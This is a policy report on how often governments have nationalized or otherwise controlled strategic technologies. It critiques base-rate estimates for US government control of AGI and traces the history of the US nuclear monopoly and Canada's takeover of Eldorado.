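# How often states have taken over strategic technologies, and what the record predicts for AI

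## What counts as a state takeover

Governments have handled technologies that matter to national power in very different ways. The United States built the atomic bomb in government-owned plants. It left aircraft and computers mostly to private companies and bought what its forces needed. It owns and runs the satellites of the Global Positioning System (GPS) and lets anyone use their signals for free. This report covers how often states take over such technologies and whether the record helps predict what governments will do about artificial intelligence (AI).

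In June 2026 President Donald Trump said that the US government might take equity stakes in three American AI developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). A month later, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (Moon, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was floating a figure of five percent for each leading company. Some forecasters expect the government to go much further and start a project modeled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the atomic bomb. The word "nationalization" can cover all of these, and *A short history of US nationalization* (TBPN Digest, 2026) applies it to everything from small shareholdings to complete government operation. That range is too broad for measuring how often nationalization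 has happened, so the terms need to be defined first.

A dual-use technology has both military and civilian uses. The standard definitions come from export law. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), and its rule *"Dual use" and other types of items subject to the EAR* defines a dual-use item as one with civil applications as well as applications in terrorism, war or weapons of mass destruction. The European Union's definition, summarized in EUR-Lex's *Dual use export controls*, covers any item, including software, that can serve both civil and military purposes. The EU's control list includes nuclear materials, electronics, computers, telecommunications, navigation and aerospace. These categories cover a large part of modern industry, most of which has never come close to a state takeover.

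A strategic technology is one that a government treats as important to national military or economic power. The White House's *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026) contains a list limited to technologies that are or may become critically important to US national security. Its fourteen areas include AI, nuclear energy, semiconductors, biotechnology, space technologies, and positioning and navigation. Events can make a technology strategic, as when synthetic rubber became an urgent concern in Washington after Japan's conquests in South-East Asia cut off most of the natural supply in 1942. A government can also treat a technology as strategic without owning it. The White House wants American leadership in all fourteen areas, but it tells federal agencies to work with private companies because those companies have critical capabilities that the government lacks.

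A state takeover happens when a government gains ownership of, or the final say over, a technology held by private parties. One form is nationalization, the transfer of a private firm or its assets to the state. Privatization is the reverse of nationalization, the transfer of state assets to private owners.

### Reference classes and base rates

One way to estimate an event's likelihood is to look at similar past cases. These cases are the reference class, and the share in which the event occurred is the base rate. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, describes three steps. The forecaster finds a class of past cases broad enough for statistics but narrow enough to be comparable to the new case, establishes the distribution of outcomes in that class, and then places the new case in that distribution.

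Flyvbjerg illustrates this with a story from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who once joined a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. The members guessed that they needed 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared from the same stage. The expert recalled that about 40 percent had given up, which is the base rate of quitting, and that the rest had all taken at least seven years. The team carried on and finished eight years later.

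It is hard to choose which class of technologies to compare AI with, because each class gives a different base rate of state takeover and the choice depends on what one thinks AI is. The logician John Venn observed in 1876 that any single thing belongs to an indefinite number of classes. AI is arguably a general-purpose technology, meaning one that keeps improving, spreads across the economy and prompts many further inventions. Computers belong in that class too, and the United States left them largely in private hands. AI may also be a source of weapons, like nuclear fission, over which the US government kept a monopoly for years. Or it could be classed as a service supplied by a few large networks, like the telephone, which many European governments ran through their post offices.

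Flyvbjerg concedes that the right reference class is harder to find for new and unfamiliar technologies, and that the method can miss outcomes without precedent. Both limits apply here, and cases are also scarce. Flyvbjerg could draw on several hundred transport forecasts, whereas a list of strategic technologies has a few dozen entries at best, many of which are not independent of one another. For example, the atomic bomb and the American synthetic rubber program both came out of the Second World War. A forecaster should treat a base rate from such a list as a starting point and expect to adjust it by a fair amount.

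### Forms of control

Governments have more options than owning a technology or leaving it alone. The main forms of control, roughly from strongest to weakest, are these:

1. State ownership and operation: the government owns the technology and public employees run it. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power producer dating from 1933, is an example.
2. State ownership with private operators: the government owns the plant and a company runs it under contract. DuPont ran the Hanford plutonium works for the Manhattan Project on these terms.
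3. Temporary wartime seizure: the government takes control of private property during an emergency and later gives it back. The US Navy did so with commercial radio stations in the First World War.
4. Chartered corporation: a statute creates a company with private owners, in whole or in part, and sets its duties and limits. Congress provided for the satellite company COMSAT in this way in 1962.
5. Brokered private monopoly: officials help one private firm to dominate a field. The Radio Corporation of America (RCA) began in 1919 with the navy's encouragement.
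6. Contract and purchase: the state pays outside developers, who go on running their own affairs. The US Army paid the University of Pennsylvania to build ENIAC, an early electronic computer.
7. Minority shareholding: the state buys or receives a small part of a company. The US government's stake in the chipmaker Intel is a recent case.
8. Regulation: private owners keep their property and the state sets rules for its use. Export licensing of dual-use goods works like this.

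This order mostly follows ownership, which is an unreliable guide to who makes the decisions. TBPN Digest points out that the federal stakes in Intel and MP Materials came with no reported board seats, which makes them something like grants that might return a profit. The Defense Production Act of 1950, by contrast, lets the government move its orders to the front of a contractor's production queue without owning any shares.

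The same statute might reach much further. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) considers a future in which the US government brings the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, into one project under its direct control. Under the act, the president can compel companies to accept contracts for national defense and can control the distribution of essential materials, services and facilities. If the government used these powers to monopolize the necessary computing hardware, it might in effect ban the largest training runs outside its own project. The AI companies would still belong to their shareholders, but contracts and rules, which sit low on the list, would have given the government most of the control that comes with nationalization.

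For this reason the definition of a takeover includes "the deciding say" as well as ownership. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* similarly treats formal seizure as the far end of a continuum. It gives more weight to who has custody of the most capable models, who decides on their release, who controls access to them, and who has the final say.

Two American episodes from 2026 show how the definition applies. A June executive order set up a voluntary arrangement for AI companies to give the government access to new models before release. Officials have no formal veto, so this falls well short of a takeover. The second episode is harder to classify. The government directed a temporary restriction on access to Anthropic's model Fable 5 because of a reported way to bypass its safeguards, overriding the company on the release of a finished product. But this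 was one decision about one model, and Anthropic kept its staff, its computing and its other products, so it looks like hurried regulation. If officials came to decide every important release, that would be a takeover, even with no change of ownership. There is no exact point where regulation becomes takeover, so anyone who counts cases has to make a judgment and defend it.

Motive also affects which cases are comparable. TBPN Digest divides American cases into those prompted by economic distress and those prompted by national security. Amtrak and Conrail emerged after private railroads had let their lines deteriorate, and the government rescued General Motors in the financial crisis that began in 2008. The state stepped in because the owners were failing, so these cases are a poor guide to a technology whose owners are thriving. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, a federal agency replaced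 private airport screeners for national security reasons. That case is closer in motive to a takeover of AI, although few people would call airport screening a strategic technology.

### Control at origin and later takeover

Discussions of state control often treat two separate questions as one. The first is who controlled the technology at its origin, meaning who made the main decisions when it was first built. The second is whether the state later took it from private owners.

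The Manhattan Project began under state control, but it was not a takeover. As TBPN Digest notes, the government created a new industry rather than seizing an existing company. No firm was making atomic bombs in 1942. The Wright brothers, by contrast, were private inventors, and aircraft makers on both sides of the Atlantic grew up as private companies. That private origin would not have helped anyone predict which states would take over their aircraft makers. France nationalized much of its military aircraft industry in 1936. The United States bought enormous numbers of warplanes from Boeing, Lockheed and Grumman during the Second World War but left their shareholders in ownership.

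The two questions also produce different base rates from the same history. In a hypothetical list of 20 strategic technologies, governments built 8 and private parties built 12, and governments later took over 3 of those 12. The rate of state control at origin is 8 in 20, or 40 percent. The rate of takeover is 3 in 12, or 25 percent, because the 8 technologies that began in state hands could not be taken over. If 2 of the 3 takeovers were wartime seizures that ended with the war, the rate of lasting takeover drops to 1 in 12, or about 8 percent. A forecaster who quotes one of these rates without saying what it measures can mislead readers by a factor of about five. One estimate for real technologies is that the US government controlled 28 percent of important innovations since the 1880s, but this measures control at origin.

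The rate of takeover is the closer guide for AI because private companies now lead the field, and a government that wants control has to get it from them. According to the Cairo Review, this would be difficult in the United States because the leading developers are bound up with cloud contracts, chip purchases, energy deals and consumer products, and a direct takeover would raise questions of compensation, liability, intellectual property and constitutional law. China's government has far more power over its companies, but it too depends on private and partly private firms, and a nationalized developer that lost its best researchers could fall behind. The organizers of the Manhattan Project did not have to compensate the owners of an established industry or keep its customers supplied.

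A reasonable objection is that AGI does not yet exist by most accounts, so who will control the first AGI is strictly a question about control at origin. A government could start its own project and get there first, as the United States did with the atomic bomb. If it hired scientists and built data centers but left the companies alone, the record of control at origin would be the right comparison. But private firms now have the specialist staff, the trained models and much of the computing, and a state project that started late would probably need all three. It would have to buy them, contract for them or take them, so the record of how governments have dealt with private owners would matter even if the project counted as the state's own invention.

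The date of a technology's origin is also open to dispute. Someone who dates the airplane to the Wright brothers' first flight in 1903 will record no government control, while someone who dates it to the mass-produced warplanes of the 1940s will record the government as the main customer, with a large say in what the factories made. AI's origin is also hard to date, because decades separate the first neural networks from the products of today's companies.

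A yes-or-no label for state control can leave out most of what is interesting about a case, even when nobody disputes the facts. The US government owns GPS, and the Space Force develops, maintains and operates its satellites and ground stations, so a yes-or-no count puts GPS alongside nuclear weapons. Yet civilians everywhere can use the signal for free, and the government publishes the information that manufacturers need to design receivers. Companies can build businesses on GPS without permission, which they cannot do with nuclear weapons. The armed forces keep a separate service for themselves and their allies, and until 2000 the government deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate, so open use has depended on a policy that the government could change.

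A useful record has to show who owned each technology, who ran it, who could use it and on whose terms, and how long the arrangement lasted. These details matter for AI because a forecast of "state control" would come true whether a government that gained control of the leading models confined them to a military network or opened them to the public, as the United States did with GPS.

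## Counting past technologies: the 28 percent estimate

In 2024, a research fellow used a list of past technologies to estimate a 28 percent rate of US government control of important innovations. The fellow wanted a starting point for forecasting whether the government would control the first AGI. Very few people have tried to count such cases, so this estimate tends to come up whenever someone wants a base rate for AI.

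### The list and the test of control

Bill Anderson-Samways, an AI policy researcher, compiled the list in 2023. It starts with the automobile in 1886, ends in 2023, and has 27.5 cases, apparently because one entry counts as half. A technology could qualify as a general-purpose technology, as an ambitious goal that a serious scientific or engineering field had explicitly pursued and reached, or as an important dual-use technology. AGI would plausibly fit all three.

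The fellow defined control as the US government's ability to make at least half of the important decisions about development and deployment in the period just before the technology first succeeded. A joint project with companies or other countries can count under this definition, and the government does not need exclusive rights to the intellectual property. The regulatory powers the government held over AI companies in 2024 would not count.

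Each technology gets a score, usually 0 or 1. The laser (1960) scores 0. The first synthetic virus, a poliovirus from 2002, scores 1, while the first synthetic bacterial genome (2010) scores 0. The electronic digital computer, which the list dates to 1943, scores 0.33 because several groups built early computers under different arrangements. This fraction is hard to square with a test of "at least half", since a single project in which the government had a third of the say would fail. It makes more sense as an average over several projects. The scores add up to 7.7, which is 28 percent of 27.5.

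The computer's score is debatable, but a score of 0 would lower the overall rate only to 27 percent, and a score of 1 would raise it only to 30 percent. No single entry can move the rate by more than about four percentage points, so a larger change would require rescoring several disputed entries.

### War, cost and contractors

The fellow then split the cases by circumstance to see whether the government's share varied. They counted the two World Wars and the Cold War as wartime, reasoning that America's other wars since 1886 threatened the country's existence less. To compare costs, they took each project's budget as a share of the economy at the time and checked whether the same share of today's economy would exceed a billion dollars, counting only spending by whoever finished the technology. The table gives the results, with a 95 percent interval for each rate that was calculated for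 this report and is explained below.

| Cases | Number | Government-controlled | Rate | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 27.5 | 7.7 | 28% | 15–47% |
| War or cold war | 15.5 | 5.37 | 35% | 16–59% |
| Peace | 12 | 2.33 | 19% | 6–48% |
| High cost | 8 | 3 | 38% | 14–69% |
| Lower cost | 19.5 | 4.7 | 24% | 10–46% |

Two illustrative scenarios for AGI combine the peacetime rate of 19 percent with the wartime rate of 35 percent. Both use a 56 percent chance of AGI within ten years, which was implied by Metaculus forecasts at the time. The peaceful scenario assumes no war or cold war for ten years and peace in 80 percent of later years. The rate for the later years is then 0.8 × 19 + 0.2 × 35, or about 22 percent, and the overall rate is 0.56 × 19 + 0.44 × 22, or about 20 percent. The other scenario assumes a cold war between the United States and China for the next ten years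 and peace in 70 percent of later years, which gives an overall rate of 30 percent. Someone certain that AGI will arrive within ten years would ignore the later years and get 19 and 35 percent instead.

The cost split matters because frontier AI is expensive. The hardware for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, cost an estimated $780 million. The fellow suggested counting each high-cost case three times, which gives 13.7 controlled cases out of 43.5, or 31 percent. The factor of three is a guess, but it matters little, because excluding all the cheaper technologies would raise the estimate only to 38 percent.

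The cost boundary is a bigger worry. ARPANET, the government-funded network that preceded the internet, cost around $675 million, which put it in the lower-cost group. If it counts as one full case of government control, moving it to the higher-cost group would raise that group's rate of government control from 38 to 44 percent and reduce the lower-cost group's rate from 24 to 20 percent.

Government employees completed 22 percent of all the technologies on the list, and outside contractors working under government control completed 6 percent, so nearly four-fifths of government-controlled innovations came from the government's own organization. But the fellow made these judgments quickly, and they depend on who counts as a government employee. The fellow counted everyone on the Manhattan Project as a government employee, whatever their other affiliations, but counted the builders of ENIAC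 at the University of Pennsylvania as academics under contract. Given DuPont's role at Hanford, another researcher could reasonably have classed the atomic bomb as contractor work.

The fellow also looked for a decline in government control over time and found no clear one. Control peaked around 1945, but that peak may be an outlier. The American share of research spending among seven large economies fell from 52 percent in 1961 to 39 percent in 2020, but the data have gaps and fluctuate a lot.

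### How much 27.5 cases can show

A share from a small sample can be far from the underlying rate just by chance. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express this. For an observed share *p* in *n* cases, with *z* set at 1.96 for 95 percent confidence, its limits are

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *p* at 0.28 and *n* at 27.5, the interval runs from about 15 to 47 percent, so the sample is compatible with governments controlling anywhere from one in seven important innovations to nearly half.

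The differences between groups are even less certain. The gap between wartime and peacetime is about 15 percentage points, and its standard error, which measures how much such a gap would typically vary by chance, is about 17 points. The gap between high-cost and lower-cost projects is 13 points, with a standard error of about 20. Statisticians usually want a gap of about two standard errors before they treat it as established, and both of these gaps are smaller than one standard error. If war made no difference, chance would still produce a gap as large as the wartime one more than a third of the time. If the gaps stayed the same size, the list would need roughly 125 cases to establish the wartime gap and about 230 to establish the cost gap, and there may never have been that many comparable technologies.

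There are still good historical reasons to think that war and cost both matter, and the fellow points out that many of the wartime technologies had an explicit military purpose. But the fellow also concedes that the wartime group roughly covers the period from 1914 to the end of the Cold War, so anything else that set those decades apart could explain the difference.

The true uncertainty is wider than these intervals because the formula assumes independent cases drawn at random. These cases are not a random sample, and several are not independent because they came out of the same war.

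### What the scores leave out

A technology scores 1 if the government controlled it when it first worked. A private project that the government seized halfway through and finished would therefore score 1, but if the government seized the industry ten years after a private project succeeded, the score would stay at 0. The 28 percent measures how often governments controlled technologies when they first worked, and shows very little about how often governments take technologies from private owners.

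The count also misses milder forms of state involvement, such as equity stakes. Global Trade Alert, which monitors governments' trade and industrial policies, counted one US government purchase of an equity stake in fifteen years, followed by three confirmed and three announced in 2025. The government can thus greatly change how it deals with strategic companies without affecting the count.

Readers of the estimate raised a related objection about the airplane, which scores 0 because the list credits it to the Wright brothers and leaves out the later warplane makers. The fellow replied that most of the scores came from Anderson-Samways, who had given reasons for each, and that the scores should be roughly right on average. One unconvinced reader argued that, by the same logic, AI is already a private invention whatever happens next, because Warren McCulloch, Walter Pitts and Frank Rosenblatt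 developed the first neural networks with minimal government involvement.

The fellow answered that nobody knows what the decisive step toward AGI will be. It might be a scientific breakthrough, a huge increase in scale or a new combination of existing methods, so a list that mixes early discoveries with later deployments is a reasonable match. This is a fair defense of the list as a rough guide, but it means that the 28 percent is an average over different kinds of event. The fellow accepted that a better method would score government control at each stage of a technology's development and weight the stages by their likely importance for AGI. *Who Will Govern Artificial Intelligence?* supports this approach. It models the politics of a strategic general-purpose technology as a life cycle in which the state, firms and researchers cooperate and clash as their goals and resources interact,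 so a single score at the start cannot capture those politics.

The same readers complained that the entries seemed arbitrary. "Nanotechnology" is a whole field, while another entry covers one technique for extending the range of hosts a virus can infect. The Standard Model of particle physics is on the list, but quantum mechanics, relativity and neural networks are not. The fellow shared the concern, blamed a lack of time for most of the gaps, and named two more, the gene-editing tool CRISPR and the F-35 fighter. Readers also questioned the score of 0 for the decoding of the human genome, since the US government started and largely funded the Human Genome Project. If the airplane and the genome both scored 1, the overall rate would rise from 28 to 35 percent. Outsiders cannot easily settle such disputes, because Anderson-Samways never published the 2023 research behind the scores.

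### A newer count

In 2025 Bill Anderson-Samways and Oscar Delaney released a revised count, with public data, in *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*. It covers 35 American innovations in five classes. The government led 40 percent of the general-purpose technologies, 57 percent of the dual-use technologies, 63 percent of the ambitious scientific and engineering projects, and 78 percent of the megaprojects, defined as those costing more than 0.1 percent of US GDP. It led only 23 percent of past AI developments.

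The general-purpose, dual-use and ambitious-project classes match the categories of the older list, and the government's share in each is well above 28 percent. A looser definition cannot explain these higher shares, because the new data's test for a government-led project is fairly demanding. The government must both decide when to start and stop development and acquire the final product.

Much of the difference probably comes from foreign inventions. The older list scores the automobile 0, although it was a German invention that the US government never had a chance to control. The newer count drops the automobile, nanotechnology, the Standard Model and many others because they were not purely American. It drops the Human Genome Project for the same reason, after that case had been scored 0 and a 1 had been proposed. If, for example, 10 of the original 27.5 cases were foreign inventions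 scored 0, removing them would raise the rate from 28 percent to 44 percent (7.7 in 17.5).

The older count estimates how often the US government controls an important invention made anywhere in the world, while the newer one estimates how often it leads an invention made in the United States. A forecaster using the newer count therefore still has to allow for the chance that AGI is developed outside the United States. If that chance were 30 percent, for instance, a rate of 40 percent for American inventions would fall back to 28 percent overall.

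The counts also differ on who developed the government-controlled technologies. In the older data most came from government employees, while in the newer data the most common arrangements are private contracts and consortia, in which the government coordinates two or more laboratories. Part of the difference is in labeling, since the newer report gives the Manhattan Project and ARPANET as examples of consortia. The discrepancy is still a good reason not to put much weight on the older split of 22 against 6 percent.

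Anderson-Samways and Delaney's data came with a tool that combines the five classes by linear regression. If the user treats all five as equally informative about AI, the tool gives a 59 percent chance of a government-led project, with a 90 percent interval from 21 to 88 percent. The researchers showed this to six professional forecasters and five policy experts, who were estimating the chance that a government-led project would build the first AI system able to speed up AI research tenfold, assuming that such a system is built in the United States by 2035. Eight of the eleven raised their forecasts slightly because of the data, and the final average was 34 percent.

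One participant noticed that the data contained no cases of nationalization, which here means a project that starts in a private laboratory and finishes in a government one. The raw base rate would then be zero, but there are too few cases to justify that certainty. Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* illustrates the same problem with an old puzzle, in which someone who has seen the sun rise three times, and knows nothing else, should not be certain that it will rise again. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed assuming at the start that every possible rate is equally likely. The estimate then becomes the number of successes plus one, divided by the number of cases plus two. For nationalization this gives 1 in 37, or about 3 percent, close to the participants' average forecast of 4 percent. The same rule raises the older estimate only from 28 to 29 percent. The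 3 percent covers only takeovers during a technology's first development, so it doesn't show how often governments nationalize an established industry.

### Selection bias in reference classes

A larger sample would reduce sampling error but not selection bias, which arises if cases got onto the list for reasons connected with government control. Both counts are open to this bias because they use lists that other people made for other purposes.

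The Standard Model, for example, is a theory, so no government could own it or take it over. It entered the data through Davidson's work on how soon AGI might arrive. *Don't rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*, which sets out the examples for that work, cites the Standard Model alongside antibiotics and the atomic bomb to show that researchers often reach ambitious goals within decades. Its list is explicitly limited to successes, leaves out many failed efforts, and is not presented as complete. This is a serious problem for predicting whether AGI will arrive, and Davidson's more conservative estimate cuts the initial yearly chance of success by a factor of three to allow for it. The problem is less serious for predicting who will control the first AGI, because that prediction only applies if somebody succeeds.

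The dual-use list has a different problem, which is that people may remember a technology as strategic because the state took it over. The list comes from *Governing 'dual-use' research in Canada* (Williams-Jones, Olivier and Smith, 2014), which defines dual-use research by its potential for both beneficial and harmful applications, especially civilian and military ones. Military applications show a similar effect, since they are easiest to see when a government has paid for them. Chlorine was an ordinary industrial chemical until armies used it as a weapon in the First World War, which is presumably why it is on the list. Many other chemicals could have been weapons, but no army adopted them and nobody now thinks of them as dual-use.

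A hypothetical example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose 100 technologies had the same military potential and governments controlled 10 of them. Historians later remember 9 of those 10 as strategic, but only 27 of the 90 that stayed private. Governments controlled 9 of the 36 technologies the historians remember, so the apparent rate of control is 25 percent when the true rate is 10 percent.

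The megaproject class is even more exposed to this bias because it is defined by large budgets, and for most of the past century few organizations other than governments could spend 0.1 percent of GDP on one project. Yet workshop participants mentioned this class most often when they explained why they had raised their forecasts. It is a good guide to AI only if expensive projects need the state, and the leading AI companies have so far raised their money from private investors.

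Some selection effects lower the estimate instead. Government programs that stayed secret are missing from every list, and so are technologies that a government took over and then neglected until they no longer seemed important. It is hard to say which effect is larger, though the bias toward famous state projects looks stronger for anything with a military use.

The cleanest solution would be to choose the cases before anyone knows their outcomes. A researcher could take a government's current list of critical technologies and record which ones the state took over in the following decades, but that would be too slow to help with AI. For past technologies, the best available substitute is to include technologies that governments could have taken over but did not, and to study each case in enough detail to see why.

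## State monopoly: nuclear weapons and nuclear power in the United States

Nuclear energy is the clearest American case of state monopoly. From 1946 the federal government owned all the plutonium and enriched uranium in the country and nearly all the equipment that could make them, and no private company could run a nuclear power station. The monopoly was relatively easy to establish because the government had built the industry itself and had few private owners to displace.

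### The Manhattan Project

The US government was slow to commit to building the atomic bomb. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, by the philosopher Toby Ord (2022), divides the six and a half years between the discovery of fission and the first working bombs into half a year with no serious government involvement, three years of minor commitment and three years of major commitment. The government spent only about $15 million before General Leslie Groves took charge in September 1942, and more than a hundred times as much in the next three years.

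The Manhattan Project spent $1.83 billion up to August 1945, or about 0.75 percent of one year's GDP. Annual spending peaked at 0.4 percent of GDP in 1944. The total was huge for one weapon but equaled only nine days of American war spending. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009) puts the first official cost estimate at about $148 million. In June 1944 the project employed over 125,000 people, about one in 500 American workers. Congressional leaders gave the War Department effectively unlimited funding that year, although they knew almost nothing about the project.

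Private firms did much of the work, but as contractors. They included DuPont at Hanford and the Mallinckrodt chemical company, which purified uranium in St. Louis. Neither firm had an established nuclear business that the government could have seized. The existing private property was mainly inventions and uranium ore.

The government sought to control atomic inventions through patents. Everyone on the project, scientific or industrial, had to assign their rights in such inventions to their government, according to a statement by Secretary of War Henry Stimson quoted in Picker (2014). The physicist Leo Szilard, who had filed a patent on the nuclear chain reaction before the American project began, wanted to be paid for it. The historian Alex Wellerstein, quoted by the public broadcaster WVIA (2008), describes the policy as an attempt at a patent monopoly on a whole new industry.

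Patents could stop private inventors from controlling the nuclear field in the United States after the war, though, as Picker points out, they would not have stopped an enemy from building a bomb. Wellerstein's *Patenting the bomb* (2008) explains that patents mattered to the Manhattan Project's administrators because the bomb was new and hardly any other rules applied to it.

### Canada takes over Eldorado

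Ore was harder to control because private companies owned the mines, the richest of which were abroad. The US Army mostly bought what it needed. It acquired 18.9 million pounds of uranium, including 13.3 million from the Belgian Congo and 2.2 million from the Canadian company Eldorado, according to a history excerpted in *Use of Canadian Uranium* (Edwards 1998).

Eldorado was a small company whose founder, Gilbert LaBine, had discovered the ore in 1930 while looking mainly for gold. The company mined it for radium, which doctors used to treat cancer, and uranium was a by-product with little value. But by 1942 Eldorado had the only working uranium refinery in North America, and the US Army needed it to process the Congolese ore as well.

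British officials raised the matter with Canada's prime minister, Mackenzie King, in June 1942. His advisers soon agreed that the government should own the deposit as well as control it. A secret order in July set aside $4.9 million to buy a controlling share of Eldorado, according to Toronto Metropolitan University's *At the Port Radium dock, sacks of uranium concentrate await shipment*. Yet Eldorado kept making its own deals with the US Army, and for a time Canadian officials could not find out what the company had promised. Meanwhile, a British-Canadian laboratory in Montreal was short of uranium.

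The Canadian government took all of Eldorado's shares under an order of January 27, 1944, cited in *The Development of the Canadian Uranium Industry* (1962). Shareholders received $1.35 a share, which the directors accepted as fair. The total was a little over $5 million, or about 18 times the $280,000 profit that Time's *Radium City* (1945) gives for 1942. When shareholders complained, officials told them not to ask questions, and the government gave its reasons only after the bombing of Hiroshima.

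The official reason was to guarantee the government's supply, but there were also doubts about Eldorado's management. The Walrus (2023) reports that audits had found material missing and that the company's sales agent, Boris Pregel, was invoicing customers through his own companies. Investigators later concluded that Pregel and two senior Eldorado men had diverted profits to firms they secretly owned. Supply was probably the stronger motive, since the government had decided on public ownership in the summer of 1942, a year before the Montreal laboratory was struggling with Pregel over prices.

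Canada's takeover of Eldorado was a true takeover and lasted until 1988, when the company passed its business to a new corporation under a law published by the Department of Justice Canada. In the 1950s private companies could mine uranium in Canada, but they had to sell it through Eldorado, as The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Eldorado Gold Mines Limited* explains. Neither of the two counts of past technologies would include this case, because they score inventions and Eldorado was only a supplier.

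### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

Congress gave the wartime arrangements a permanent legal basis in the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. The Act created a five-member civilian Atomic Energy Commission and gave it the Manhattan Project's materials, weapons, plants and patents. The rules were stricter for materials that were closer to being usable in a bomb.

Private parties could still own uranium and thorium ore. Under section 5, miners needed a license to transfer ore once it was mined, and the commission could requisition ore or deposits if it paid for them. It could also guarantee prices to miners. On public land, the government reserved newly claimed uranium for itself.

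The government owned all fissionable material, including any produced in the future. The term covered plutonium, enriched uranium and any other material that the commission judged capable of releasing substantial energy through a chain reaction. The commission could distribute it to laboratories, hospitals and licensed users, but never enough for a bomb, and the recipients could not own it.

Section 4 made the commission the sole owner of plants for producing this material, except for research equipment too small to make enough for a bomb within a reasonable time. Section 6 barred everyone else from making or acquiring atomic weapons without the commission's permission. The commission itself needed the president's consent to make them, renewed at least once a year.

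Section 7 required the commission to report on the likely social, economic and international effects of any new civilian use, then wait until Congress had been in session for 90 days before licensing it. The section also barred licenses for activities that produced fissionable material, except small-scale research. An ordinary uranium reactor makes plutonium as it runs, so this effectively banned private nuclear power stations.

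Section 10 put information under similar control. It defined "restricted data" as all data on making atomic weapons, producing fissionable material or using it to generate power, unless the commission decided that publication was safe. The definition had no exception for private research, so a physicist's own calculations could be restricted from the start. Passing on such data with intent to injure the United States was punishable by up to 20 years in prison or, if a jury recommended it, by life imprisonment or death. Contractors and licensees also could not give employees access to the data until the FBI had investigated those employees.

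Section 11 barred new patents on inventions useful only for producing fissionable material or for atomic weapons, and revoked existing ones. If an invention had other uses too, the inventor kept the patent but could not enforce it against anyone using the invention for those two purposes. Inventors had to report relevant discoveries to the commission, usually within 60 days. For civilian uses, the commission could let all its licensees use an essential patent if they paid the owner a reasonable royalty.

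Congress promised compensation for whatever the government took. Under section 13, an owner who rejected the commission's figure received half of it immediately and could sue for more. The government took private property when it revoked patents and claimed fissionable material, but hardly anyone outside the government owned either, so the promise was unlikely to cost much.

### Government plants and private operators

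The commission owned the plants but continued the wartime practice of hiring companies to run them. Section 4 required these contractors to report on their work, accept frequent inspections, follow security rules and get permission before subcontracting. The companies managed daily operations, but the president decided each year how much fissionable material they would make.

The limits of the contractors' position became clear in 1964, when President Lyndon Johnson cut the production of plutonium and enriched uranium. According to the *Annual Report to Congress of the Atomic Energy Commission for 1964* (1965), the commission chose four of its 14 plutonium reactors for closure, and the government expected about 24 percent of the 8,300 jobs at Hanford to go. The commission was also replacing Hanford's single contractor with several, and it considered whether applicants would help bring other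 business to the area. A private owner might have looked for other customers, but the contractors owned neither the reactors nor the plutonium.

### From ownership to licensing

Congress began to loosen the monopoly with the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954*, which let private companies own nuclear facilities, including reactors, under license. Britain and France, by contrast, gave nuclear power to state-owned bodies. American electricity companies still could not own their fuel, because Congress considered government title to all fissionable material, which it renamed "special nuclear material", essential to national security. Companies paid to use the fuel and received a fair price for the plutonium their reactors made, which also belonged to the government.

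Ten years later, this arrangement was becoming expensive. The commission estimated that fuel for private reactors might tie up three or four billion dollars of government money by 1980. Some utilities were also ready to build without federal aid. Jersey Central Power & Light, for example, had chosen a large reactor at Oyster Creek, New Jersey, because it expected the plant to compete with fossil-fuel plants.

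On August 26, 1964, Johnson signed a law that ended compulsory federal ownership of nuclear fuel. Johnson (1964) said in *Remarks Upon Signing Bill Permitting Private Ownership of Nuclear Materials* that the requirement was no longer appropriate for a growing civilian industry. Private ownership was optional at first. From 1969, companies could also pay the commission to enrich their own uranium at the government's plants. Private ownership became compulsory for power reactor fuel after June 1973, when companies had to buy the fuel they were leasing or return it.

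The industry was still young, however. The commission had not yet found any type of reactor to be of "practical value", the legal condition for a commercial license, so it licensed every power reactor as research. The coal industry and the mineworkers' union asked the commission to make such a finding, which would in effect have ended direct federal aid for new reactors of the type it covered.

The government kept uranium enrichment for much longer. In 1992 Congress created a government corporation, the United States Enrichment Corporation, to run the business, and in 1998 the government sold it to private shareholders. The company leased its old enrichment plants from the government. It stopped enriching uranium at the last of them in 2013 and emerged from bankruptcy as Centrus Energy in 2014. The government never privatized nuclear weapons. It still owns the warheads and the main plants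 that make them, and contractors still run those plants.

Since 2025 the government has returned to the civilian industry as an investor. In October 2025 it agreed with Brookfield and Cameco, the owners of the reactor maker Westinghouse, to arrange financing for at least $80 billion of new reactors. (Cameco took on Eldorado's business in 1988.) Once the government commits to building the reactors, it can receive 20 percent of Westinghouse's cash distributions above $17.5 billion. In January 2026 the Department of Energy awarded $2.7 billion in enrichment contracts, split equally among three companies, one of them a Centrus subsidiary. These deals give the government a financial interest in the industry and some influence over what gets built, but far less control than the government had in 1946.

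### Why the monopoly worked

A nuclear bomb needs material that is very hard to make. The Hiroshima bomb used uranium-235, which makes up only 0.7 percent of natural uranium and is chemically identical to the rest. The government built the Oak Ridge complex mainly to separate uranium-235, and the complex took 60 percent of the Manhattan Project's money. Few private companies could have afforded such a plant, and none could easily have hidden one. Officials could also weigh and lock up the separated uranium, so they could lend small amounts to a laboratory and check that the laboratory returned them.

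Control of uranium ore was less secure. The United States and Britain controlled about 90 percent of the world's high-grade ore by the end of the war, but Ord points out that lower-grade ore is too plentiful for that control to have lasted. By 1956 more than 900 American mines were producing uranium. The government could tolerate this because nobody could make a bomb from ore without plants like the ones it owned.

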